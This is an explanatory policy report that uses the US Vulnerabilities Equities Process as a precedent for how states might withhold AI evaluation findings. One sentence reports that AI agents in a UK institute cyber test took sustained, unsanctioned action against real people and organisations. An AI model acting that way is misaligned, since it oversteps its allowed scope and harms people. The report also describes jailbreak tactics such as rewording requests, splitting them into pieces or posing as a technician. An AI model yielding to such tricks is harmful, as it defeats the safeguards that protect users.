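# Vulnerability equities processes as a precedent for states withholding AI evaluation findings

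## Software flaws, AI evaluations and the question of who is told

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone could exploit. Governments look for vulnerabilities in software, partly to protect their own networks and partly because they can use unrepaired ones to get into other people's. When they find one, they must decide whom to tell. The United States has a formal procedure for this decision, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

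Some governments have recently begun to test advanced AI models, and the tests produce similar secrets. A tester may learn that a model can break into a company's network unaided, or that an oddly phrased request bypasses its safeguards. In December 2026 the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and were withholding their methods. People in software security have argued for decades over who else should be told of such a discovery, and how soon. It is unclear how far states' past handling of software flaws predicts what they will do with findings about AI.

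### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a firm sells a program that hospitals use to send X-ray images to one another. Because of a programmer's mistake that nobody has noticed, the program skips the password check when someone types a user name longer than 200 characters. This mistake is a vulnerability. A security researcher named Ana discovers it when she types a very long name and sees strangers' scans. She then writes ten lines of code that repeat the trick on any copy of the program. This code is an exploit. If she wrote it only to show that the flaw is real, it is called proof-of-concept code.

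At this point neither the firm nor the public knows about the flaw, which makes it a zero-day. It is called that because there have been zero days in which to repair it (The Washington Times, 2017).

If Ana posts her discovery on a blog, any criminal who reads it can get into the hospitals' files before the firm has done anything, but if she tells only the firm, it may do nothing about the report for a year. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that handles such reports, describes a long-running dispute in which vendors think it irresponsible to publish before a patch exists and finders think it irresponsible to take so long over the patch. The usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately, the vendor repairs it, and both publish at an agreed time.

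*Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) sets out the steps. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it in July 2026 with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and cyber-security bodies from Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. If the firm followed this advice, it would answer Ana within two or three business days, judge how serious the flaw is, write a fix and let her check that it works. Meanwhile, both sides would keep quiet for an agreed period, called the embargo. The firm would then release the patch, a piece of code that replaces the faulty part, with a public notice giving the affected versions, the cause, whether anyone has already exploited the flaw, and the flaw's number in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

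Ana's ten lines keep working in each hospital until it installs the patch, and the notice has now told everyone that the flaw exists. CISA and its co-authors still advise against fixing flaws silently, because far fewer customers install a patch when they haven't been told what it is for.

They also give two warnings about embargoes. A long embargo does not necessarily reduce the risk, since an attacker may find the same flaw independently (rediscovery). And the more parties an embargo includes, the likelier it is that one of them will leak the flaw. A government deciding whether to warn its allies faces both the risk of rediscovery, which is a reason to tell people soon, and the risk of leaks, which is a reason to tell few of them.

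Now change the finder. An analyst at an intelligence agency types the long name instead of Ana, and it turns out that a rival country's military clinics use the same program. The flaw has become a way to read the medical records of that country's officers. It is also still a hole in every hospital at home, and because the firm sells one program to everybody, a public patch closes the hole for both. NSA (2026) describes its own mission in terms that contain the whole dilemma: it supplies foreign signals intelligence, and it also defends the government's national security systems. The agency that put its name to the advice on embargoes therefore has reasons, on other days, to want no disclosure at all. (The advice is for software suppliers, so this is a tension and not quite a contradiction.)

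### What AI institutes look for

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. The two that matter most here are British and American.

The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after their public release and studies how to make them safer. Its tasks also include informing policymakers in the UK and allied governments about emerging capabilities and risks. It has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

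Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the autumn of 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Most of the documents and events of 2026 carry the name CAISI. According to its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, above all in cyber-security, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses adversaries' AI systems and international competition,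 and represents US interests abroad against what the government regards as burdensome foreign regulation. NIST's list of tasks does not include informing allied governments, which is one of the British body's tasks.

The institutes run two main kinds of test. One kind is the dangerous-capability evaluation, in which the tester switches off the model's protections to find out whether it can do a harmful task, such as breaking into the hospital program when given a copy. The UK's AI Security Institute has built large sets of these tests, covering cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, and models' ability to act on their own. Some are simulated attacks with many steps, in which the model has to work through a whole computer network. In 2026 the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations from beginning to end, and that the length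 of the cyber tasks models can finish alone had been doubling every few months.

A safeguard test measures how hard someone has to work, with a model's protections switched on, to make it do what its developer has forbidden. When the model refuses a request, the tester might reword it, split it into harmless-looking pieces or pose as a hospital technician. A method that succeeds is called a safeguard bypass, or jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to state exactly what their safeguards must prevent and against whom, to collect evidence that they do, and to keep testing after release, because people keep inventing new bypasses. In late 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised two years of the institute's work and reported that safeguards were improving but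 that every system tested remained vulnerable. In February 2026, the institute's staff published an automated technique that generates bypasses for the best-defended systems.

In an afternoon with the hospital program, testers could thus discover three things: that the model can find flaws of this sort, that a certain trick makes it do so for anyone, and the flaw with the long user name itself, which is an ordinary zero-day except that a machine found it. All three are evaluation findings, meaning anything relevant to security that someone learns by testing an AI model.

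### States that cannot test for themselves

Most states cannot make these discoveries first-hand, partly because they lack money and staff, though access is probably the harder problem. The institutes see unreleased models because developers let them. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that CAISI's new agreements with the three companies in May 2026 were voluntary, relied on the companies to share information, and gave the centre versions with safeguards reduced or removed. A government without such an agreement has to wait until the model is on sale, and then gets a version with its safeguards in place.

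A government can download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained network for anyone to run, and run whatever tests it likes. But open models lag behind closed ones. The British institute found in 2026 that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute also found that measured capability changes when testers let a model use more computing power, so a government with a small budget may conclude that a model cannot do something that it can.

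Such a state depends on what its partner states tell it. A partner state here is one that cooperates with the finder's state on intelligence or AI testing. Some of this sharing does happen. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share what they learned, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. The British institute signed an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 that includes sharing research findings, and the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security in June.

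The testers also have close ties to intelligence agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Defense Department and the NSA among the American centre's partners in a task force on national security testing. The interim director of the British institute used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. It makes sense to consult the people who know most about cyber-attacks when testing models for cyber-attack skills, but these ties also mean that a finding with offensive uses can quickly reach someone who would like to use it.

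A state that tests AI models, like one that finds software flaws, learns things that help it defend its own systems and attack other people's. In both cases, telling others may remove that advantage. If the cases are alike in this respect, what states have done with software flaws should be some guide to what they will do with evaluation findings.

Parts of the comparison are already familiar. The UK's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre explored it in September 2025 in the institute's *From bugs to bypasses*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies thought that companies which reward outsiders for reporting safeguard bypasses could benefit much as ordinary software has from vulnerability disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How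 to Fix It* that researchers who find a jailbreak still have no safe and reliable way to report it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier urged caution about the whole analogy, because a patch for a machine-learning system often closes the hole only partly and makes the system work less well.

These writers mostly consider situations like Ana's, where an outsider has something to tell a company. When a government makes the finding, the company often already knows because it handed over the model for testing, but other governments and the public are not told.

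### Four reasons for silence

A government that doesn't disclose a finding may be hoarding it, but there are other explanations, and confusing them would lead to the wrong lessons from the record. Suppose the AI institute of Arvenia, a fictional country, discovers that a new model can shut down a common make of power-station controller, and Arvenia tells no other state.

- Strategic withholding is keeping a finding back to gain or preserve an advantage over others. Arvenia's intelligence service wants to be able to switch off a neighbour's power stations.
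- Protective delay is keeping it back for a limited time so that defences can be ready first. Arvenia is giving the maker of the controller six weeks to finish a patch.
- Commercial confidentiality protects a company's secrets. Arvenia's report describes how the developer's safety filters work, and the testing agreement forbids passing that on.
- Political embarrassment protects officials. Arvenia's industry minister called the model perfectly safe last Tuesday.

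All four cases look the same to the neighbour, whose power stations are exposed in each. They differ in what would end the silence. A patch ends a protective delay. If the concern is commercial secrets, Arvenia could still send a shorter report that leaves out the filters, and the British institute's guidance on safeguards already assumes that developers will show some details only to some parties. Embarrassment may end when the minister leaves office, and some institutions publish despite it. In 2026 the British institute published an account of how AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Strategic withholding has no natural end until the secret loses its value.

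The best evidence of strategic withholding would be a record of the decision in which officials gave intelligence or military use as their reason. Proof that the state had used the finding against someone would be nearly as good. Without either, an outsider could check whether officials stayed silent after a patch was released, or refused to send even a bare warning ("check your controllers") that would reveal neither a technique nor a trade secret. If an institute regularly published results of no use to an attacker and regularly withheld the others, that pattern would be more persuasive than any single case.

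Outsiders can seldom do any of this, because states classify the records and conceal the operations. To see a pattern, they would need a dated list of everything the institute had found, and any public list would omit the findings that matter most. Even the general rules can stay secret for a long time. The US government first disclosed which agencies take part in its decisions on software flaws, and the criteria they use, in November 2017. Motives can also be mixed. Arvenia may begin with an honest six-week delay, discover in the fifth week that its intelligence service has come to value the technique, and extend the delay without anyone ever deciding to withhold the finding.

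The American centre is an example of an evaluator whose silence is hard to explain. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), published in November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, that members of Congress had been asking why since August, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the government might mute findings to please the technology industry, which would be a mix of commercial and political motives. Outsiders could not distinguish this from secrecy for intelligence purposes. The centre may also simply have had too few people to write up its work. It had lost two directors since April, had no permanent replacement, and was running on $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. The White House did not answer specific questions about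 the centre. Later that month the centre requested public comments on a draft guide to testing, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), so it was still releasing some work, though not test results.

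## How the US government decides whether to disclose a flaw

When an analyst at an American intelligence agency finds that entering a very long user name gives access to the hospital program, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process normally requires the agency to bring the flaw to a board of ten departments and agencies. Each of them may have an equity in the flaw, meaning a stake in what happens to it. The Department of Homeland Security has an equity in keeping criminals out of American hospitals, and the CIA has one in reading the medical records of a rival's officers. The board can have someone tell the firm about the flaw, or it can restrict the flaw, which means keeping knowledge of it inside the government, and possibly among chosen partners, so that spies, soldiers or police can use it.

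*Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, a charter dated 15 November 2017, sets out the rules. It favours disclosure unless the government has a demonstrable and overriding interest in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes. The charter describes disclosure as clearly right in "the vast majority of cases". It is hard to establish whether the board follows this policy in practice, because the government has published figures for only one year.

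### From a secret directive to a public charter

The process is based on paragraph 49 of a cyber-security directive that President George W. Bush signed in 2008, and on a joint plan for using offensive capabilities to defend American information systems. The first version of the process took effect on 16 February 2010. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, and Michael Daniel recall in *After the Flood* (2026) that the idea had support within the NSA, whose own hackers wanted vendors to know about some flaws because they were so dangerous.

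The process barely ran for its first three years. Daniel, formerly President Obama's cyber-security adviser, told the journalist Kim Zetter in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it knew about, and that it did so internally, without the results reaching the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security policy.

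The public first learned of the process in 2014, and only because of a scandal over Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that websites use to encrypt traffic. Security researchers had discovered the flaw, which had existed since 2012. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known of it for at least two years and had used it to collect intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, denied this and said the government would have disclosed so severe a flaw. To support that claim, it revealed a review process "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities". As Zetter points out, it did not mention that most agencies had ignored the process until the year before.

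A lawsuit made the 2010 charter public in 2016. Civil liberties groups saw that only government agencies took part in the decisions and that nobody outside those agencies supervised them. The government issued the revised charter in 2017. The Washington Times reported that the government was under pressure at the time over hoarded exploits and over hacking tools, such as EternalBlue, that it had lost and others had used in large attacks. The new version put the NSC's staff in charge of the process and gave priority to the public's interest, whereas the 2010 text had emphasised the government's.

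No successor to the 2017 charter had become public by early December 2026. Title 50 of the U.S. Code, in the text certified in April 2026, still defines the process by reference to the 2017 document "or any successor document". Healey and Daniel argued in September for changes to the process, which suggests that it was still running in roughly its old form.

The government could still revise the process quietly. The charter is a policy, not a statute, so a president can replace it without asking Congress, and one of its annexes is already secret. By law, an intelligence agency must report a significant change in how it decides which flaws to submit to the congressional intelligence committees within 30 days, but the report does not have to be public. A new voting rule for the board would not have to be reported under this law.

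In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-12, on protecting the government's most sensitive systems. HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* (2026) reports that it expanded the NSA's authority and replaced directives from 1990 and 2022. The memorandum does not govern what the government tells software vendors, but it strengthened the NSA, which handles the VEP's paperwork.

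### The hospital flaw goes to the board

To enter the process, a flaw must be newly discovered and not publicly known. "Newly discovered" means that the government found it after 16 February 2010, though agencies may submit older flaws. Under the charter, a flaw is publicly known if anyone can read about it in public or if the vendor is aware of it. So if someone told the vendor about a flaw before the government found it, the flaw would count as publicly known even if the public had never heard of it, and the board would not review it.

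The charter does not treat some weaknesses as vulnerabilities for this purpose, so they are not reviewed. One is a misconfiguration, such as a hospital setting up the program badly. Another is a device designed without security, such as a scanner whose maker never gave it a password. Flaws that outside researchers report, or that investigators find while responding to an attack, also skip the review if they are meant to be disclosed quickly.

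The user-name flaw qualifies. Suppose the analyst works for the CIA. The CIA must submit the flaw "as soon as is practicable", with no fixed deadline. The submission must describe the flaw, identify the affected products and recommend either disclosure or restriction. In this example, the CIA recommends restriction.

The submission goes to the NSA, which serves as the VEP's Executive Secretariat. The charter requires the secretariat to be neutral and independent, but the NSA also looks for flaws, uses them, and has people on the board. The secretariat passes messages between agencies, records every flaw submitted and every decision, documents disputes, and writes an annual report. The NSC official who directs the process may give the job to another agency if that agency's head agrees.

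From here there are deadlines, all in business days. Say the secretariat acknowledges the CIA's submission on Monday 1 March 2027.

- By Tuesday 2 March it must have notified the contact person at each participating agency and asked whether the agency has an equity at stake.
- By Tuesday 9 March, five business days later, any agency that claims an equity must state whether it agrees with the CIA. Homeland Security does not.
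- By Thursday 18 March the CIA's experts must have held talks with Homeland Security and the secretariat to look for a consensus. The charter allows seven business days for this and is unclear about when they begin; this date assumes that they follow the other five.

When talks between agencies about a flaw fail, the participants write up options for the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly, or sooner in an emergency. Its members represent the heads of their agencies, which are the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. Justice includes the FBI, and Homeland Security includes the Secret Service. Defense includes Cyber Command, which conducts military cyber operations, and both the defensive and the spying sides of the NSA. Commerce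 also houses the American AI institute.

The health department is not on the list of participating agencies, which is a drawback when the flaw is in hospital software. An agency not on the list may take part if it can show responsibility for the flaw or an equity in it, but it must first learn that the flaw exists.

The board aims for consensus, and if the agencies with equities already agree, it ratifies their recommendation. Otherwise it votes, though the public text does not specify the majority needed or whether the Defense Department's several bodies share one vote. Suppose that on Wednesday 31 March it votes for disclosure. This is only a preliminary determination. An agency that claimed an equity has five more business days, until 7 April, to contest it and give reasons, and the dispute then goes through the NSC's usual process for resolving disagreements between agencies. The charter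 sets no time limit for that stage. The flaw stays secret until it ends, so an appeal against restriction changes nothing in the meantime, but an appeal against disclosure causes at least some delay even if it fails.

If the CIA stops contesting disclosure, it must inform the vendor, because the submitting agency is presumed to know the flaw best, although it may hand the task to another agency. It should do so within seven business days "when possible", which in this case means by Friday 16 April. The contested flaw has then taken about six and a half weeks to get from acknowledgement to the first e-mail to the vendor, with every deadline met. The vendor can now start on a patch. The CIA must follow up so that the board can judge whether the vendor's response is good enough, and if the vendor is slow to act, the government may find other ways to reduce the danger.

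If the board had voted to keep the flaw secret, it would have reviewed the flaw again each year until someone disclosed it, the public learned of it, or some other measure made it harmless. Between reviews, any agency that sees an attacker using a flaw the government is keeping secret must report this immediately, and discussions must start by the next business day. This rule depends on somebody noticing the attack, and the vendor, the one party that could easily look for it, does not know what to look for.

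### What the board weighs

The charter's second annex lists the considerations for these decisions in four groups. They are written as questions, with no weights or scoring rule, and the board may consider other factors.

The defensive group is by far the longest. It starts with the threat: where the product is used, how widely, in how many versions, and whether attackers would be likely to exploit the flaw if they knew of it. It then covers the access an attacker would need, whether the flaw does harm by itself, and how likely others are to discover it. The hospital flaw is worrying on nearly all of these counts, since anyone who can reach the log-in screen can use it and someone will eventually trigger it by accident.

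Some defensive questions can weigh against disclosure. The board must also consider whether attackers could use a patch to work out the flaw, and whether enough users would install the patch to outweigh the help it gave attackers. It considers how soon users would install it and what share of systems would still lack it a year later. Hospitals, for example, are slow to update their machines. An official could argue in good faith that publishing a patch half of them will ignore does more harm than saying nothing, but an official who wanted to keep the flaw for other reasons could make the same argument.

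The second group covers intelligence, law enforcement and operations. Members ask whether the flaw can help to collect intelligence or evidence, or support a cyber operation, and how much it has yielded so far and might yield later. They ask whether it works against especially important targets, or protects soldiers or civilians. They also have to ask whether they could get the same benefit another way. If the CIA already has a source inside the military clinics, the flaw is worth less. They also consider whether disclosure would reveal how the agencies work.

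The commercial group has only one question, about the risks to the government's relations with industry if its knowledge of the flaw were revealed.

The last group, on international partnerships, bears most directly on allies. It also has one question, built the same way: if American knowledge of the flaw became known, "what risks could that pose for USG [US government] international relations"? Suppose hospitals in Canada run the same program. To answer the question, the board would consider how Canadian ministers might react to learning that Washington had known all along, rather than the risk of criminals getting into Canadian patients' files. The question covers only the diplomatic damage from being found out, and the surest way to limit that damage is to keep the knowledge secret.

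The process can also be read more generously, as leaving room for allies' interests. A State Department official could argue to the board that, because a secret may leak, the US should warn an ally before the ally learns of it from a newspaper. The defensive questions about where a product is used and how much users rely on its security are not limited to the United States. But the annex's question about who would actually install a patch refers specifically to American government systems, businesses and consumers. A member can bring up Canadian hospitals, for example, but nothing in the public charter requires it.

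It is unclear how agencies turn such questions into a decision. Under the charter, they should use repeatable methods "to the extent possible and practical", based on how common a product is, how much people rely on it and how severe the flaw is. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft who has also advised the government, doubts that this can work. She told Zetter that even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk from many of its own flaws, because other companies build its code into medical devices and bank machines without Microsoft knowing. The ten agencies involved probably can't tell where all that code is used either.

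### Between telling the firm and telling nobody

The charter gives the board four options between a public patch and total silence. The hospital flaw shows what each would mean in practice.

The government could send certain organisations a protective measure without explaining the flaw. For example, it might advise American hospitals to block user names longer than 50 characters without telling them why, though a technician could quickly guess the reason. It could limit its own use of the flaw, for instance to a rival's military clinics. It could also inform the vendor by "indirect means", a phrase the charter uses but does not explain.

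The fourth option is to inform American and allied government bodies at a classified level. This is the charter's only express provision for warning other states, and it is optional. No rule requires the board to consider it in each case or specifies which allies to warn or how soon. A classified warning is also hard to use. Canadian officials who received one could protect their own networks, but they might not be free to tell a hospital why it should change its settings.

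The charter's opening section also mentions partners. It describes restriction as limiting knowledge of a flaw to the US government "and potentially other partners" so that it can be used for purposes such as intelligence and military operations. The government may therefore tell an ally about a flaw because the ally is in danger or because it can help exploit the flaw, and the same secret briefing could serve both purposes. Even if there were a count of how often the government had told its allies about flaws, it would not show how often the aim was to protect them.

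### What escapes the vote

The charter allows certain categories of flaw to stay out of the board's review because of agreements with partners and sensitive operations. The details are in Annex C, which is classified. An agency that holds such a flaw lists it in its own catalogue and reports it directly to the board's chair. The other members learn how many flaws each agency has excluded, but not what they are.

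According to a separate passage, agreements with foreign or private partners, such as non-disclosure agreements and memoranda of understanding, may restrict what the government can do with a flaw. Zetter takes this to mean that flaws bought under a non-disclosure agreement, or received from a foreign government under a memorandum, are exempt from review. The public wording is less definite, stating only that some categories "may be excluded". Whether that covers every purchased flaw depends on an annex that is not public.

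Zetter explains that sellers ask for a non-disclosure agreement when they have not sold a flaw exclusively and want to offer it to other customers. If a broker sells the user-name trick to the CIA on those terms, other buyers may already have it, which is about the strongest defensive reason to get it patched. But the agreement may also keep the flaw from going to the review board. If so, an agency that dislikes the review has an incentive to buy flaws rather than look for them. No public evidence shows that agencies act on this incentive.

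A flaw reported by an ally raises a similar difficulty. If British intelligence tells the US government about the flaw in the hospital program on condition that it not be shared, the board cannot order disclosure without breaking a promise. The British government then decides, through its own procedure, whether to tell the vendor.

An agency that finds a flaw in any cryptographic function the NSA has certified or approved, in hardware or software, must report it to the NSA as soon as practical. The same rule applies to flaws in government-built equipment that the NSA has certified. The NSA, rather than the agency that found the flaw, then "will assume responsibility" for it and submits it to the process.

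The board should still get to decide under this rule, so it is not an exemption. The rule also makes sense because the NSA knows which secret systems rely on the function and who would need to replace it first. But it gives one agency many roles. The NSA approved the cryptography, decides what to recommend and, as the submitting agency, will inform the vendor if the board votes for disclosure. It also runs the secretariat that receives the submission, and its staff attend the board's meetings. The rule covers more than military radios, since the NSA also approves some encryption methods that ordinary web browsers use, such as the AES-256 cipher.

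The rule applies when a government agency discovers the flaw. A company that finds a weakness in encryption, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026, has no duty under the charter to tell anyone.

### Thirty-nine disclosures

Congress has never written the review itself into law, but it has required reports on it. A December 2019 law requires the Director of National Intelligence to send the congressional intelligence committees a classified report each year. The report must give the number of flaws that agencies submitted for review, the number that the government disclosed to vendors or the public, and the number that did not go through review, by category. An unclassified appendix must give the number disclosed and how many of those are known to have been patched. In March 2022, Congress also required the appendix to be published.

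Only one has come out. Senator Ron Wyden published it as the Biden administration was ending, and it covers fiscal year 2023, which ran from October 2022 to September 2023. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the process that year. Of these, 29 were new submissions. The other ten came from earlier years and had gone through reconsideration, which means that the board had kept them secret at least once before. The number patched is given as unknown, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. (The document is a single page and manages to cite the wrong section of the law.)

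The government could not report how often its disclosures had led to repairs. This is odd, because the charter expects the agency that tells a vendor about a flaw to follow up so that the board can judge the vendor's response. Perhaps agencies follow up case by case and nobody adds up the results, or perhaps the task falls to bodies outside the intelligence community, such as CISA. It is also possible that nobody follows up.

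Zetter notes that the government should have produced appendices going back to 2018. No figures for fiscal 2024 or later appear to be public either.

The larger gap is the number of flaws that the government kept. Officials have long maintained that they disclose more than 90 per cent of the flaws that go through review. To check this for the new submissions of 2023, call the number kept R. The share disclosed is then

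29 / (29 + R).

The published figures are compatible with very different disclosure rates. If the government kept three flaws, it disclosed 91 per cent and the officials were right, but if it kept four, it disclosed 88 per cent and they were wrong. The share was 50 per cent if it kept as many as it disclosed, and 22 per cent if it kept a hundred.

The ten reconsidered flaws are weak evidence about how many flaws the government keeps. If earlier years looked like 2023 and the 90 per cent claim held throughout, the government would have kept about three new flaws a year, and the ten it released in 2023 would amount to more than three years' worth. The board may have cleared out a group of old flaws that had stopped being useful, or the government may have been keeping rather more than three a year. One year's figures are not enough to tell which.

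Even if confirmed, the 90 per cent disclosure figure would cover only flaws that went through review, leaving out any that were exempted. It also gives every flaw equal weight, so a government could truthfully claim the same rate after disclosing ninety trivial flaws and withholding ten that gave access to every bank in the world.

The intelligence committees see more than the public does, but they can't work out how many flaws the government kept secret in a year by subtracting disclosures from submissions. Some of a year's disclosures come from earlier years' submissions, as ten of the 39 did, and some of its submissions may still be awaiting a decision when the year ends. A report on all the flaws currently being withheld, with their ages, would be far more informative, but the statute does not require one.

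### Stockpiles, seats and the coming flood

Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, gave the fullest official defence of the process in *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*, a White House essay published with the 2017 charter. He rejected immediate disclosure of every flaw as "tantamount to unilateral disarmament". He argued that other states and criminals would go on collecting flaws, while the United States would lose a means of identifying attackers, gathering evidence and hitting back. He knew of no country that disclosed every flaw it found. He also thought it irresponsible to keep every flaw secret, which he said many countries choose to do.

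This argument is partly persuasive. Some attackers are hard to watch in any other way, and a state that gave up every such tool would be worse off. Joyce's further argument is weaker. He wrote that the government's disclosures are unlikely to close the particular holes its adversaries are using, because it cannot see what they have discovered. But for the same reason, it cannot know that few flaws are known to both sides. It should also be less confident that nobody else has found a flaw it keeps.

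Joyce also predicted "breathless claims" of massive stockpiles, called them untrue, and promised annual reports that would support him. He may well have been right, but in nine years the promised evidence has amounted to one page, which a senator published under a law Congress had to pass after Joyce made his promise. That page omits the size of the stockpile, which would settle the question.

Joyce answered the complaint that nobody on the board speaks for the public by saying that agencies with protective missions take part, as do State and Commerce, whose concerns are wider than spying. His answer would be stronger if outsiders could see how often those agencies prevail. An aide to Senator Wyden told Zetter that the public does not know how many decisions are unanimous, how many come from offensive agencies outvoting defensive ones, or how many follow an appeal. Publishing these totals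 would not reveal any individual flaw.

Healey worries instead that the White House can reset the policy that even a well-behaved board follows. He saw the 90 per cent figure as one of the few places where a president could set the balance between attack and defence. A new administration could decide that the government was disclosing too much, and the default might become to keep a flaw unless someone had a reason to release it. He said this early in President Trump's second term, when the administration had promised more offensive hacking. Nothing public shows that the default has changed, but with no figures after 2023, a change would not be publicly visible.

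The newest objection is about the number of flaws to review. The board made 29 new disclosures in fiscal 2023, fewer than three per monthly meeting. Even allowing for the unknown number it kept, a process in which ten agencies can argue over each flaw suits a caseload of about that size. AI models now find flaws much faster. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, which describes models finding exploitable flaws without human help, in the United States and China, and a growing tension between offensive and defensive equities. Healey and Daniel expect a flood of vulnerabilities and conclude that the American process for retaining them has to change.

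In July 2026 the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to help open-source projects and infrastructure companies receive reports of flaws and patch them much faster. It can help only with flaws that someone has decided to pass on. If an agency's model finds three hundred flaws in a week, the board will have to either let most of them wait, which keeps them secret, or approve the agency's recommendations in batches. Batch approval would be quicker, but it would return most of the decisions to the agency that found the flaws.

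## When withholding pays and what it costs

The VEP's charter gives no rule for weighing the benefit of using a secret flaw against the danger of leaving it unpatched. The decision model below is this report's own simplified rule for doing so.

### A calculation for the hospital flaw

A state gains by keeping a flaw secret when

V + D > p × (H_own + w × H_partner).

V is the flaw's operational value to the state's spies, soldiers or police. D is the harm that disclosure would cause, mainly by helping attackers target anyone slow to install the patch. The remaining terms count against withholding. The chance that a hostile party finds the flaw while the state is keeping it secret is p, and H_own and H_partner are the harm that would follow at home and in partner states. The weight w is how much the state cares about its partners' harm. It is 0 if the United States ignores harm to a Canadian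 hospital and 1 if it treats that hospital like an American one.

For the flaw with the long user name, suppose that V is 50, D is 10, p is 0.5, H_own is 80 and H_partner is 70, all in arbitrary units. Secrecy is then worth 60. If w is 0, the expected harm is 0.5 × 80 = 40, and the United States keeps the flaw. If w is 1, the expected harm is 0.5 × 150 = 75, and it tells the vendor. The break-even weight is 4/7, so Canada's exposure changes the decision only if American officials count harm to Canadians at more than about 57% of the rate for harm to Americans.

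With the other numbers fixed, a state that ignores its partners withholds until p reaches 0.75, and a state that counts them fully stops when p reaches 0.4. Between those values, the decision depends on w, which the public charter does not set. The charter does cover diplomatic damage, but that damage harms the United States, so it belongs in H_own.

The formula also helps separate strategic withholding, which rests on V, from protective delay, which rests on D. Suppose the CIA has no use for the flaw, so V is 0. A D of 10 can still justify waiting six weeks for a patch if p over those weeks is 0.05, because the expected harm is then 4, or 7.5 with Canadians counted in full. The same D cannot justify years of silence, during which p might rise to 0.5.

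Real governments have more than two options. A private warning to Canada would reduce H_partner and preserve most of V, though it might leak and so raise p. Officials would also be guessing at every number. Researchers have published more evidence on p than on the others.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied records of more than 200 zero-day exploits, covering 2002 to 2016. A private research group, which they call BUSBY, gave the RAND Corporation these records, of a kind outsiders almost never see. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying flaws other people had since found and made public. They then calculated what share of a stockpile would become public between clear-outs, when the owner removes the exposed flaws. With yearly clear-outs, the median was 5.76 per cent, usually quoted as 5.7. With a clear-out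 every 90 days it was 0.87 per cent, and with none in 14 years it was about 40 per cent.

Other results in the same report make secrecy look less safe. Ablon and Bogart followed 127 of the exploits from discovery to exposure, using methods from medical studies of patient survival. They estimated an average life of 6.9 years, but a quarter of the exploits lasted no more than about 18 months. If the risk of exposure were constant, an average life of 6.9 years would imply a risk of about 13 per cent a year, more than double the headline figure. The two figures probably differ because they are based on partly different sets of exploits, and because the lower one is a median over years that varied widely.

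They found no type of flaw that reliably lasted longer than the others, so a review board could not use a flaw's type to judge whether it was safe to withhold. Flaws the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. The sample was small, but the result raises doubts about a process that may exempt from review flaws an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead used bug reports for 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the OpenSSL encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it independently. Nobody has much reason to report a flaw once a patch is public, so they could see only rediscoveries that came before the patch. They found that 340 of the flaws, or 12.7 per cent, had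 been rediscovered. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android. For OpenSSL it was only 2 flaws out of 57, but the project's records were poor and omit the double discovery of Heartbleed, which a Google researcher and a Finnish company found within days of each other.

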